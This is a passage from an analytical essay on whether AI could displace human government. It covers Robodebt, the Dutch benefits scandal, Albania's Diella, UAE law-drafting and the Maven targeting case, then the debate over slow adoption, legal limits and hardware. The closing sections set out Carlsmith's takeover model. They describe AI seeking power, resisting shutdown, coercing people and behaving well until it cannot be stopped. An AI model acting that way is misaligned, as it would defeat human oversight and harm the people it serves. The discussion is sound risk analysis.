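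Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. Her tax record shows A$13,000, which the software averages over the year to A$500 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar above A$100, the software calculates that she was overpaid A$200 in each of the 13 fortnights. It bills her A$2,600, although she owes nothing.

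Officials had previously checked such mismatches with employers. The new system left recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips that were years old. When Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in 2021, he found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, partly by seizing tax refunds.

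A government department always held the legal authority and could have stopped the scheme at any time. Lawyers in its partner department had doubted in 2014 that averaging was lawful. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, so no court ruled on the question and the scheme continued for everybody else. The government conceded the point only in November 2019, when Deanna Amato took the government to the Federal Court. It announced refunds in May 2020.

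Catherine Holmes, who led a royal commission into the scheme, called it "neither fair nor legal" in her 2023 report. She found that Scott Morrison, who took the proposal to cabinet as a minister and later became prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejects. In 2024 the Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken their code of conduct, but those who had already left faced no penalty. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

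The Dutch scandal involved a more sophisticated system and a harsher law. For over a decade, the tax authority wrongly accused parents of childcare benefit fraud. From 2013 it used a model that learned from past cases to score applications for risk. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that not having Dutch nationality raised a person's score. An official then reviewed the high-scoring cases, but the system gave no reason for the score.

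The software selected whom to investigate, and people decided what happened next. Under the authority's reading of the law, a parent who had received €10,000 and could not account for a few hundred of it had to repay all of it. The country's highest administrative court upheld that reading for years, until October 2019. The National Ombudsman had criticised the authority's treatment of parents in 2017. A parliamentary inquiry, in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), blamed ministers, parliament and the judges as well as the tax authority.

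The state has since recognised around 40,000 parents as victims, and was still processing compensation claims years after the scheme ended. Mark Rutte's government resigned over the affair in January 2021, but he was prime minister again a year later. Prosecutors declined to pursue the tax authority. The data protection regulator fined it €2.75 million for its use of nationality data, so the money went from one part of the state to another.

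Neither system was intelligent by the standards of 2026. A better model would have avoided the averaging error, which a competent accountant could have spotted, and might not have treated nationality as a sign of fraud. But it would not have softened the Dutch repayment rule or made Australian officials act on their lawyers' advice.

### Albania's virtual minister

Albania went furthest in making an AI look like a government official. Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on the government's website for public services. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a minister who would make public tenders "100% incorruptible". Several people had promoted AI politicians before him. AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* starts its history with a 2017 petition to put a Russian voice assistant, Alisa, on the presidential ballot, though the organiser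 seems never to have submitted the candidacy.

Diella did not legally become a minister. Albania's constitution requires cabinet members to be natural persons, according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025), and the president's decree gave Diella no post. The Albanian Government's cabinet list makes Rama responsible for "the establishment and functioning" of the virtual ministry. The announcement therefore put Rama in charge of a computer system without transferring any power from people to software.

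Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the provisions. The Court rejected the request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons a month later. 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026) reports the Court's finding that Diella is a platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently. The decrees addressed one person, Rama, and set no general rules, so the Court could not review them as it would a law. The Court also held that the members of parliament had no standing to complain about a conflict between state institutions.

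*Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes the Court as saying that the rules on who may hold office do not apply to Diella, because it is a program and not a person. The fact that would disqualify Diella as a minister therefore helped protect the decrees from challenge. Two judges dissented and wanted the Court to examine the substance of the case. They argued that presenting software as a minister was more than a matter of image, because a minister must be someone who bears political and legal responsibility.

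The majority nevertheless set limits that other courts may find useful. It held that AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace a public power, and that responsibility always stays with the official legally assigned the task. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) adds that institutions must be able to suspend a system if someone may have manipulated its data. A concurring judge thought the majority had gone beyond what the applicants had asked. Nobody has applied these limits to a working system, because the procurement system Rama promised does not exist yet.

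Diella's actual work is more modest. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports that it has had over three million interactions with the public and helped with more than 160,000 documents. There is no public record of Diella awarding a contract or rejecting a bid. In Albeu's *Ka më shumë akses në kontratat publike*, Rama describes 450 pages of technical specifications for an AI procurement system that the World Bank had approved and engineers were about to start building. NOA's *Anëtarësimi në BE/ Rama* (2026) reports that he wants the reform finished in 2027, partly because the European Union requires better procurement before Albania can join.

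In November 2026 the government presented a new model of centralised purchasing, in which AI will analyse risks and prepare documents. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes Rama announcing a second system, Gjoni, and promising that losing bidders will be able to check "every single page of the process". This is a sensible safeguard if those pages include the reasons for the decision. The Dutch officials could also check their cases by hand, but their system gave them only a score.

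Rama's larger promise, that software would remove corruption, depends on corruption happening when somebody compares the bids. But it can also happen earlier, when an official writes the requirements so that only one company can meet them, or inside the agency that runs the software. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders in return for kickbacks. The case is still open, and the tenders in question did not include Diella's own development. Still, the people running an automated procurement system would be at least as well placed to cheat as the people it replaced.

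### Drafting laws in the United Arab Emirates

In a more ambitious plan, the United Arab Emirates' Cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office in April 2025 to help draft and review laws with AI. The Cabinet said this could make lawmaking up to 70% faster.

In January 2026, the UAE government clarified the design in a white paper with the consultancy PwC and the Emirati technology company Presight. According to WAM's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026), the white paper describes a "digital twin", a live computer model of the country's laws and regulations. The model is meant to track changes in real time, simulate the effects of a rule on the economy and society, and propose amendments. It would also connect to the courts and the systems that enforce the law. Nandkeolyar reports in *UAE introduces inaugural whitepaper on regulatory intelligence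 at Davos* that the white paper assigns AI the role of an assistant and keeps human judgement as the final authority.

In the UAE, the Cabinet proposes federal laws, a partly elected council discusses them, and the rulers of the seven emirates ratify them. The same bodies can repeal a law. Voters cannot remove the rulers, so the check on a bad AI-drafted law is mostly inside the government that commissioned the draft.

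Faster drafting could weaken that check even if a human still signs every law. If each law takes 70% less time to draft, the same staff can draft more than three times as many. Each law will then get less attention unless reviewers also become three times as fast or the government hires more of them. AI could help the reviewers too, but a mistake that both the drafting and reviewing systems were prone to would probably get through.

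It is too early to know whether this will happen. Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 Maryam Al Hammadi, the minister who runs the Cabinet's secretariat, said the government was still developing its legislative intelligence system. Other parts of the government may change sooner. Mondaq's *The UAE Artificial Intelligence And Data Authority* (2026) describes a Cabinet target, announced in April, of moving half of federal sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years. In June the government created a single authority for AI and data, which reports to the Cabinet. Progress towards the Cabinet's target is hard to measure, since answering a question about office hours and refusing a residence permit are both services. Even if AI agents handled only the simple half, fewer officials would know how to do the work.

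### Maven and the school in Minab

Weber's definition centres on force. Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to analyse drone footage with AI. Palantir, an American software company, now supplies a version that combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence, and helps military staff find targets and plan strikes.

In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, Maven helped the American military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in the southern town of Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's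 *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

Both accounts could be true. If a database still listed the building as a military site, the software could have worked as designed by displaying that record accurately, and officers could still have relied on it too much by not looking for newer images. To settle the matter, the Pentagon would have to say how old the record was, what warnings staff received, and whether anyone who could have canceled the strike saw them.

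American commanders had legal authority over the strike. The system reportedly used Anthropic's Claude, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision. According to The Next Web, he also said he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in that strike. The military had not told the public.

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but people could have spent longer on each, because staff may have chosen many of the targets before the war and several teams can work at once. Fifty teams sharing the work evenly would have had 72 minutes per target, while five would have had about seven. Amodei's statement that a human decides is compatible with either figure, though they imply very different amounts of control. The amount of control matters more here than in the other cases because nobody can reverse a strike, so only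 a review beforehand can help. A slow appeal against a welfare department is still worth something, because the department can return money years later.

### Algocracy

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher set out a theory of rule by algorithm. He took the word "algocracy" from the sociologist A. Aneesh and used it for a system of governance that computer algorithms organise and structure. An algocracy exists to the extent that algorithms determine which options people have and what happens to them, even if the machines neither want power nor understand what they are doing.

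Danaher adapts a worry about rule by experts that the philosopher David Estlund had analysed. If some public decisions are better than others by a standard that does not depend on who made them, and algorithms reach the better decisions more reliably than people do, there is a strong case for letting the algorithms decide. But if people cannot follow the reasoning or take part in it, the decisions lose a source of legitimacy, however good they are. Danaher doubts that either resisting such systems or accommodating them, for example with human review, would work well.

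The five cases fit his definition better than they fit his argument, which assumes that the algorithm is good at its job.

| System | What the software did | Who held legal authority | Who could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Calculated debts and sent notices | A government department | The department, a tribunal case by case, or the courts |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Chose whom to investigate | The tax authority | The authority, ministers or the highest administrative court |
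| Diella | Answered questions and helped with documents | Rama and the existing officials | Rama or parliament |
| Emirati law-drafting | Meant to draft, monitor and propose changes to laws | The Cabinet and the seven rulers | The same bodies |
| Maven | Helped to find targets and plan strikes | American commanders | Nobody, after the strike |

Robodebt was less accurate than the officials it replaced, so governments evidently do not require an algorithm to outperform people before relying on it. They may adopt one because it is cheap, or because the expected savings are already in a budget.

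Danaher also distinguishes systems that are hidden from systems that are too complex to understand. Robodebt's method could be explained in a paragraph, but recipients did not know what it was, and publishing it earlier would have helped them a good deal. The Dutch risk scores were harder to interpret, even for the officials who used them. A large language model would be harder still, since nobody can read the reason for a decision directly from billions of weights. A model can write an explanation, but the explanation may not describe how it reached the decision.

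Humans kept formal authority in all five cases, and there is little else to report so far about Diella and the Emirati system. The other three systems handled very large numbers of decisions about individual people or places. Officials or judges could have corrected the Australian and Dutch errors years earlier, but the people who first noticed the problem lacked the power to change the policy, and those with that power had reasons not to investigate.

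Many governments now answer such concerns by requiring a human to check what an algorithm recommends. Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people are mostly unable to do the checking the policies expect, and that the requirement can make a faulty system look acceptable. Checking only a small share of cases also leaves most errors uncorrected. If software decides 100,000 cases and gets 5% wrong, officials who review one case in ten and notice half of the mistakes they see will correct 250 errors and miss 4,750. The people affected by the missed errors would have to notice them and appeal, which was hardest for Robodebt's victims when they were ill, poor or had thrown away their payslips.

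## Why do some analysts think AI will not displace human government soon?

Many analysts accept that officials rely too much on faulty software, but still expect people to keep governing for decades. Some argue that institutions adopt new technology slowly. Others point to the law, the hardware that AI runs on, or the number of governments and people who would resist.

### How slowly technology spreads

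*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), by Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case that AI will change society slowly. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can and should control, and that its large effects on the economy and society will take decades. They also call electricity and the internet normal technologies, so the term does not mean unimportant.

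Some analysts separate AI methods from applications and adoption. Methods are general techniques, such as large language models. Applications are products that use a method for a particular job, such as software that helps a tax office choose which returns to check. Adoption is the decision to use a product. A laboratory may improve a method in weeks, but turning it into a reliable product takes trials with real users, and the organisation that buys it still has to change its staff's habits and sometimes its rules.

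Safety concerns slow the adoption of AI further where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do or what will happen to them, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on statistical techniques that are decades old. A more complex tool from Epic, a medical software company, illustrates the danger. It was meant to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly repeating the doctor's diagnosis.

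Narayanan and Kapoor see a lag in generative AI similar to the one with electricity. Electricity did little for factories' productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came once owners had redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they trained their workers. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, or 12 to 84 minutes of a 40-hour week.

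The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) replies that this evidence comes from the most cautious users, and that the most aggressive ones will set the pace. Its forecasters care mainly about AI companies, governments and militaries. Government staff do not always wait for an official purchase, and in one survey 51% used AI daily or several times a week. The paper also mentions press reports from April 2025 that President Trump's tariff rates matched a method that four popular chatbots suggested. The government denied using AI but would not say who had calculated the rates.

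These two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Hours of use are a poor measure of influence, because an official can take a tariff formula from a chatbot in one session. But dependence that is hard to reverse takes years to develop, so slow diffusion protects better against it than against bad advice reaching a minister. Some offices automate quickly, though, as Australia's welfare department did with Robodebt.

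The two groups also disagree about why AI learns slowly in the real world. DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because nobody could safely let them make millions of mistakes on public roads. The AI Futures Project answers that some teenagers drive passably after 10 or 20 hours of practice. It therefore attributes the delay to how inefficiently today's AI learns from data, which may improve. LeCun uses the same comparison to argue that language models are a dead end. The comparison can't settle the disagreement without evidence of how fast that inefficiency is shrinking.

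Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that AI will keep getting more capable, but they think people can keep it from gaining power. They propose limiting what each system can access, making its actions reversible, auditing it, and adding automatic cut-offs like the ones that halt trading on a stock exchange. They expect most companies to want such controls because badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. For example, the cautious self-driving company Waymo pulled ahead, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence.

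The AI Futures Project thinks these controls will work only while AI is close to human ability. The argument from market forces also applies poorly to governments. A robotaxi company that causes crashes loses customers, but people on benefits cannot switch to another welfare department, and Robodebt's errors brought in money for the government for years. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, partly because much of it is classified, so their case does not cover the use of force, which is central to Weber's definition of the state.

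### What the two sides agree on

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk later in 2025, lists 11 points on which both groups agree. They defined "strong AGI" as systems that learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and do so faster and more cheaply. They agreed that AI will broadly behave like a normal technology before strong AGI, but not if strong AGI is developed and deployed within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would have failed in that case. Both groups also said that current AIs should not have autonomous control over government decisions.

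Both sides thought AI might saturate most existing benchmarks, including ARC-AGI-3, by 2027 or 2028, and GPT-6.2 Astra has already scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with an adapter. Both also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. The mathematical results of 2026 put that in doubt, although people chose the problems. Neither side would be much surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029.

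The remaining disagreement is mostly about where strong AGI could come from. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Thomas Larsen expect companies to reach it soon after they automate AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can build it in a laboratory, because a system has to learn by acting in the world, at the speed real events happen.

Both men have kept to their view in 2026. In Mounk's interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expected the effects to take decades. But in May they pointed out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that slow diffusion does not protect against everything, because a criminal who wants to use AI for an attack does not have to wait for an organisation to adopt it.

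In September, after Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its research and development, Narayanan wrote that people would remain a bottleneck because some essential work is too hard to specify as a task. He considered this good because it gives people enough contact with the process to stay in control. He added that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement could break this balance. His confidence therefore depends on people keeping a necessary role in AI research, which the forecasters of 2027 expect them to lose.

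*AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argues that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, its past pace does not show that it belongs in the same category as electricity. That is a fair criticism, but anyone who thinks AI will be the first general-purpose technology to transform whole societies in a few years still has to explain why it would be an exception.

### What the law reserves for people

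Constitutions give public office to human beings. The president of the United States must be a natural-born citizen aged at least 35, and changing that would take a constitutional amendment, which three-quarters of the states must approve. Software cannot vote, and a court cannot send it to prison. Albania's Constitutional Court relied on the fact that Diella is a program, not a person.

These rules matter because, for an AI to govern, judges, police and soldiers would have to accept its orders as binding or fail to notice where the orders came from. Some of the roles also serve purposes other than accuracy. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI #191* that a jury exists to check the state and protect the innocent, so an AI's greater accuracy would not justify replacing it. He would let jurors consult an AI and overrule it.

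However, decisions can move from officials to computers while the law stays the same. Australian social security law lets the department head arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and treats those decisions as the department head's own. The department head can therefore be legally responsible for a hundred thousand decisions without having read any of them.

Such an arrangement can last for centuries. In Japan, from 1603 to 1868, the emperors formally appointed the Tokugawa shoguns, who held the real power. The emperor's formal authority still mattered at the end, because opponents of the last shogun overthrew the regime in the emperor's name, though they kept much of the power for themselves. A legal right that nobody exercises can be useful later, but only to people strong enough to enforce it.

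Legislators could try to close the gap by writing rules for each government AI system. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* argues that this is unlikely to work, because building such a system involves too many design choices for Congress to foresee. The article also argues that relying on the executive's good faith would be unwise, and proposes that Congress approve certain high-risk deployments before they begin. This would give elected officials a real veto, but it would do less to prevent staff from later relying on a system that Congress approved as an assistant without checking its work.

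Officials could also face pressure to give up that control if AI produced better results. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz rejects handing the future to AI but expects very strong forces to push that way once superintelligence exists, because every known alternative would look worse in some respect. If he is right, officials would be legally required to refuse better decisions year after year, and some might stop refusing long before anyone amended a constitution.

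### Chips, electricity and repairs

AI systems run on machines that people build, power and repair. The Dutch company ASML makes the only lithography machines that can print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips. A data centre needs a grid connection, cooling, and technicians who replace failed parts. Police can enter the building, and a government can order the electricity company to cut off its power.

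Robots are not ready to take over the work of maintaining AI hardware, as Google DeepMind's results with human-like hands showed. An AI that lost all human cooperation would therefore lose its hardware, either immediately or as parts wore out. It would need people to keep working for it, because it paid, persuaded or threatened them, or because they did not realise they were working for an AI.

Governments can use their control over hardware to restrict the training of new models more easily than the running of copies of existing ones. Some downloadable models have about a trillion weights. At one byte each, these take up a terabyte, which fits in the memory of a single server with eight high-end chips. In May, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to the enriched uranium needed for nuclear weapons, because its core techniques are well known and downloadable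 models trail the best ones by only months. They were arguing against strict controls on AI, but the point also weakens the claim that governments could switch it off.

Governments would also need to know where the chips are. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises a strategy from RAND, an American research organisation, recommending that the United States invest now in information about who has computing power and in technology for verifying agreements. The recommendation, made in September 2026, implies that the government does not yet have enough of either.

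A greater difficulty is that people may not want to use the switch. Suppose an official suspects that a system running benefit payments has begun to act against its instructions. If p is the chance that the suspicion is right, H the harm from leaving a faulty system on, and C the cost of shutting it down, then shutting it down is worth the cost only if

p × H > C, or p > C ÷ H

As a hypothetical example, if an AI system could cause $100 billion in harm and shutting it down would cost $10 billion, the official should shut it down once the chance of that harm passes 10%. If the ministry later depends on the system so heavily that a shutdown would cost $40 billion, the threshold rises to 40%. The hardware would be just as easy to unplug, but a reasonable official would tolerate much more suspicion before doing so. A state could keep the cost of a shutdown low by retaining trained staff and a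 working manual procedure, but budget officials would see that expense every year.

Fear of a rival also discourages governments from restricting AI. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work closely. Imitation closes about half of that larger gap, and a slower leader gives followers less to imitate. It concludes that if American companies' computing power were limited, the United States would lose a good part of its lead but probably not all of it. This weakens the usual excuse for inaction, provided that Chinese companies do not make advances of their own while American ones wait.

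### Many governments and scattered knowledge

There are nearly 200 states, and most have their own courts, armed forces and police. An AI system that gained control of one government would still face the others. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 20 major states had an independent 10% chance of losing control to AI in some period. The chance that all 20 would lose control is 1 in 100 billion billion, though the chance that at least one would is about 88%.

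So having many governments strongly protects against the loss of human rule everywhere, but not against its loss in at least one country. The first figure also assumes that the governments' risks are independent, which is doubtful. If 20 governments ran the same two or three companies' models, one hidden fault could affect most of them at once. The risks would be closer to independent if states bought from different suppliers and kept some work away from AI.

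Divided power within a state also slows change. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that decades of "accumulating veto points" have made the American government bad at preparing for AI risks. But those veto points, such as courts, committees and rival agencies, would also obstruct a president who wanted to transfer power to software.

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave a deeper reason to doubt any central ruler's abilities. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued against economic planning because most useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place". His examples include a shipper who earns a living by using cargo steamers that would otherwise travel empty or half-filled. No planner could gather all such facts, because they are scattered among millions of people and change constantly.

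Prices let people use this knowledge without collecting it. If tin becomes scarcer, its price rises and manufacturers use less of it, although hardly any of them know whether a mine has closed or a new use has appeared. On Hayek's view, even a planner who could calculate very well would lack the facts. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so AI may have to learn it separately in each industry, or even each organisation.

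But AI could collect knowledge in a way that Hayek's planner could not. The AI Futures Project notes that ChatGPT already has a few hundred million conversations a day and asks how efficient it would have to become to learn about society from them. If every office had a copy of a model, a shipper could tell one copy about the half-empty ship, and all the others could have the information within seconds. That would remove much of the difficulty that Hayek saw in communicating such knowledge.

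Some of the difficulty would remain. People have reasons to hide things from a ruler, such as what they earn or how cheaply they could do a job. Other facts do not exist until someone acts. For example, a shopkeeper may not know the lowest price she would accept until a buyer offers it. An AI could learn these things only by observing people trade, so it would have to leave them free to trade.

Hayek's argument that knowledge is scattered across society is a good reason to expect an AI to run an economy badly from the centre, but a much weaker reason to think it could not govern. Monarchs governed large countries without knowing the prices of goods because they left markets alone and let local officials deal with local matters, and an AI could do the same. Deciding who may vote or whom the army should fight takes far less information than planning an economy.

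### The political response in late 2026

Another reason to think displacement is remote is that people can see it coming and may act. On 29 September 2026, several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed under the accord to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

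Members of Congress have proposed going further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

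None of these is law, and any bill that Congress has not passed by the end of its term on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law. Even if the new Congress passed it in January, they would not begin until the middle of 2028, and the AI Futures Project expects AI systems to be better at research than the best human teams by then. Companies are also trying to shape the legislation. According to *AI #191*, a leaked draft that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress was similar to the FRONTIER Act but weaker.

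Anthropic is the clearest case so far of a leading developer slowing itself. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes him explaining that Anthropic wanted better protection for the model's weights and better alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its developers intend. No incident prompted the delay. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, with more than 100 others to follow, and will wait longer if its precautions are still inadequate in January.

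The six-week delay to pretraining probably has only a tiny effect on capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that his group's model estimates a median delay to dangerous capabilities of two to three days, which the forecasters think is slightly too low. The delay is this short because smaller-scale research continues during the six weeks with help from Anthropic's existing models, and pretraining can use the findings when it starts in January.

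Amodei also wants a law that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after a much more capable model is ready before using it to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. These waits would matter more than the training delay because they would recur with each new model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

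| Length of each wait | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

All the figures are medians or single results from one model. Under that model in August, the speed-up METR found at Anthropic had less than a 4% chance. The figures also assume that the rule applies every time, and Lifland calls his assumption for the longer wait generous. But the delays are modest because research continues with the previous system, which is only slightly worse, while a new one waits, and this reason does not depend on the model's details.

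Outsiders cannot check most of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one, and that the company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in an October filing to investors. The filing is some evidence that the delay is real, because a false statement there would carry legal risk. Anthropic itself also decides which research counts as safety work and so is exempt from the 14-day wait.

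Amodei still opposes a pause in AI development, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risks very low would take many years of slowdown and an agreement with China. In July, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040. The political response so far is therefore evidence that companies and legislators will act, but only through draft bills and steps measured in weeks, while the people most worried are asking for a delay of more than a decade.

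### If AGI came soon

If the forecasters who expect AGI in 2027 are right, its arrival would weaken some of the arguments above more than others. It would most weaken the argument that AI will spread slowly, because Narayanan and Kapoor concede that strong AGI within a decade would refute their view. A system that met only a weaker definition of AGI, such as outperforming professionals at desk work inside one company, would not refute it, because the argument would still hold during the years governments could take to adopt the system.

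Laws on office and voting would still apply the day after AGI arrived, and the number of states would be the same. Officials might become less able to judge the advice they were getting, and this could happen quickly if the best adviser in every ministry were a machine. Humans would also keep control over hardware as long as machines needed people to do physical work, as a purely cognitive AGI still would. That control would weaken if the same AI went on to solve robotics, or if thousands of people were willing to maintain the data centres for pay.

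Hayek's argument is easier to challenge. The joint list defines strong AGI as able to learn and adapt as well as top humans, so copies of it could pick up local knowledge as a new employee does. They would still have to deal with people who did not want to tell them the truth.

Political action to prevent displacement depends above all on having enough time. A law passed in 2029 after a warning in 2027 would be of little use if the dangerous system arrived in 2028, but it could be very useful if AGI took until 2050. Forecasts that AGI will arrive sooner therefore give sceptics who relied on slow adoption or future legislation good reason to think displacement has become more likely. They give less reason to sceptics who relied on human control of armies, courts and power stations, unless those sceptics also believe that the people in charge would cooperate with the machine.

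## By what routes could human government be displaced all the same?

Laws, power switches and rival governments protect human rule only while people are able and willing to use them. Researchers have described three ways this could stop being true. AI systems could overpower the people in charge, a small group could use AI to do without everyone else's cooperation, or people could hand over so much work to AI that nobody could take control back.

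### Carlsmith's six steps to a takeover

An AI system could try to take control without hating people or craving power, because money, computing power and protection from being switched off would help with almost any goal. An agent told to raise a company's sales, for example, can do more with a bigger budget and can do nothing once someone shuts it down.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke this worry into six steps that people can dispute one at a time. He estimated the probability of each step happening by 2070, assuming that the earlier steps had happened.

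| Step | Probability | Main reason it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can affordably build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands what power would let it do | 65% | It may take longer |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | Collections of specialised tools might do the same work |
| 3. Building such AI so that it never seeks power in unintended ways is much harder than building a version that would, but still looks good enough to use | 40% | Testing may reveal most problems, and liability may deter companies |
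| 4. Some of these systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Smaller failures may already have prompted action |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | People may contain it |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | The AI systems might create a good future |

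The probabilities multiply to

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

or about 5%. The sixth step concerns how bad the outcome would be, so the chance that humans lose power is the product of the first five, 5.4%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

| Change to Carlsmith's original figures | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| Step 1 rises from 65% to 95% | 7.5% |
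| Steps 1 and 2 become certain | 9.9% |
| Step 3 rises from 40% to 80% | 10.3% |
| Step 5 falls from 40% to 10% | 1.3% |

Forecasts of early AGI mainly affect step 1, and even if that step were certain, the total would rise only to 7.9%. The total depends more on whether developers can make AI safe and whether governments can contain a failure. But Carlsmith thinks very fast progress would leave people less time to learn from failures, so an early date for AGI should also raise the probability of step 5.

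Carlsmith cautions readers against putting much weight on the numbers. When he tried low and high values for every step, the combined probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. Splitting an argument into many steps can also bias the answer downwards, because people are reluctant to call any single step nearly certain. Six steps at 90% each, for example, give only 53%. To test for this bias, Carlsmith rewrote the argument in three steps and got 4.6%, though he admitted that he was used to thinking in six.

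Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where Carlsmith worked, asked reviewers of the argument for their own figures, and their totals differed widely. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, gave 65%, more than three million times the 0.00002% given by the philosopher David Thorstad. The argument leaves so much room for judgement that it is more useful for organising the disagreement than for settling it.

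The fifth step looks weakest. Carlsmith compares $1 trillion of damage to about six Hurricane Katrinas, and he cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, which its government survived. A disaster caused by AI would also alarm people, so companies might recall products and governments might ban some systems, much as accidents helped turn the United States away from nuclear power.

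Carlsmith describes ways that response could fail. An AI system that understood its position could behave well for years and act only when people could no longer stop it. Companies that used safer methods despite their drawbacks could fall behind companies that did not.

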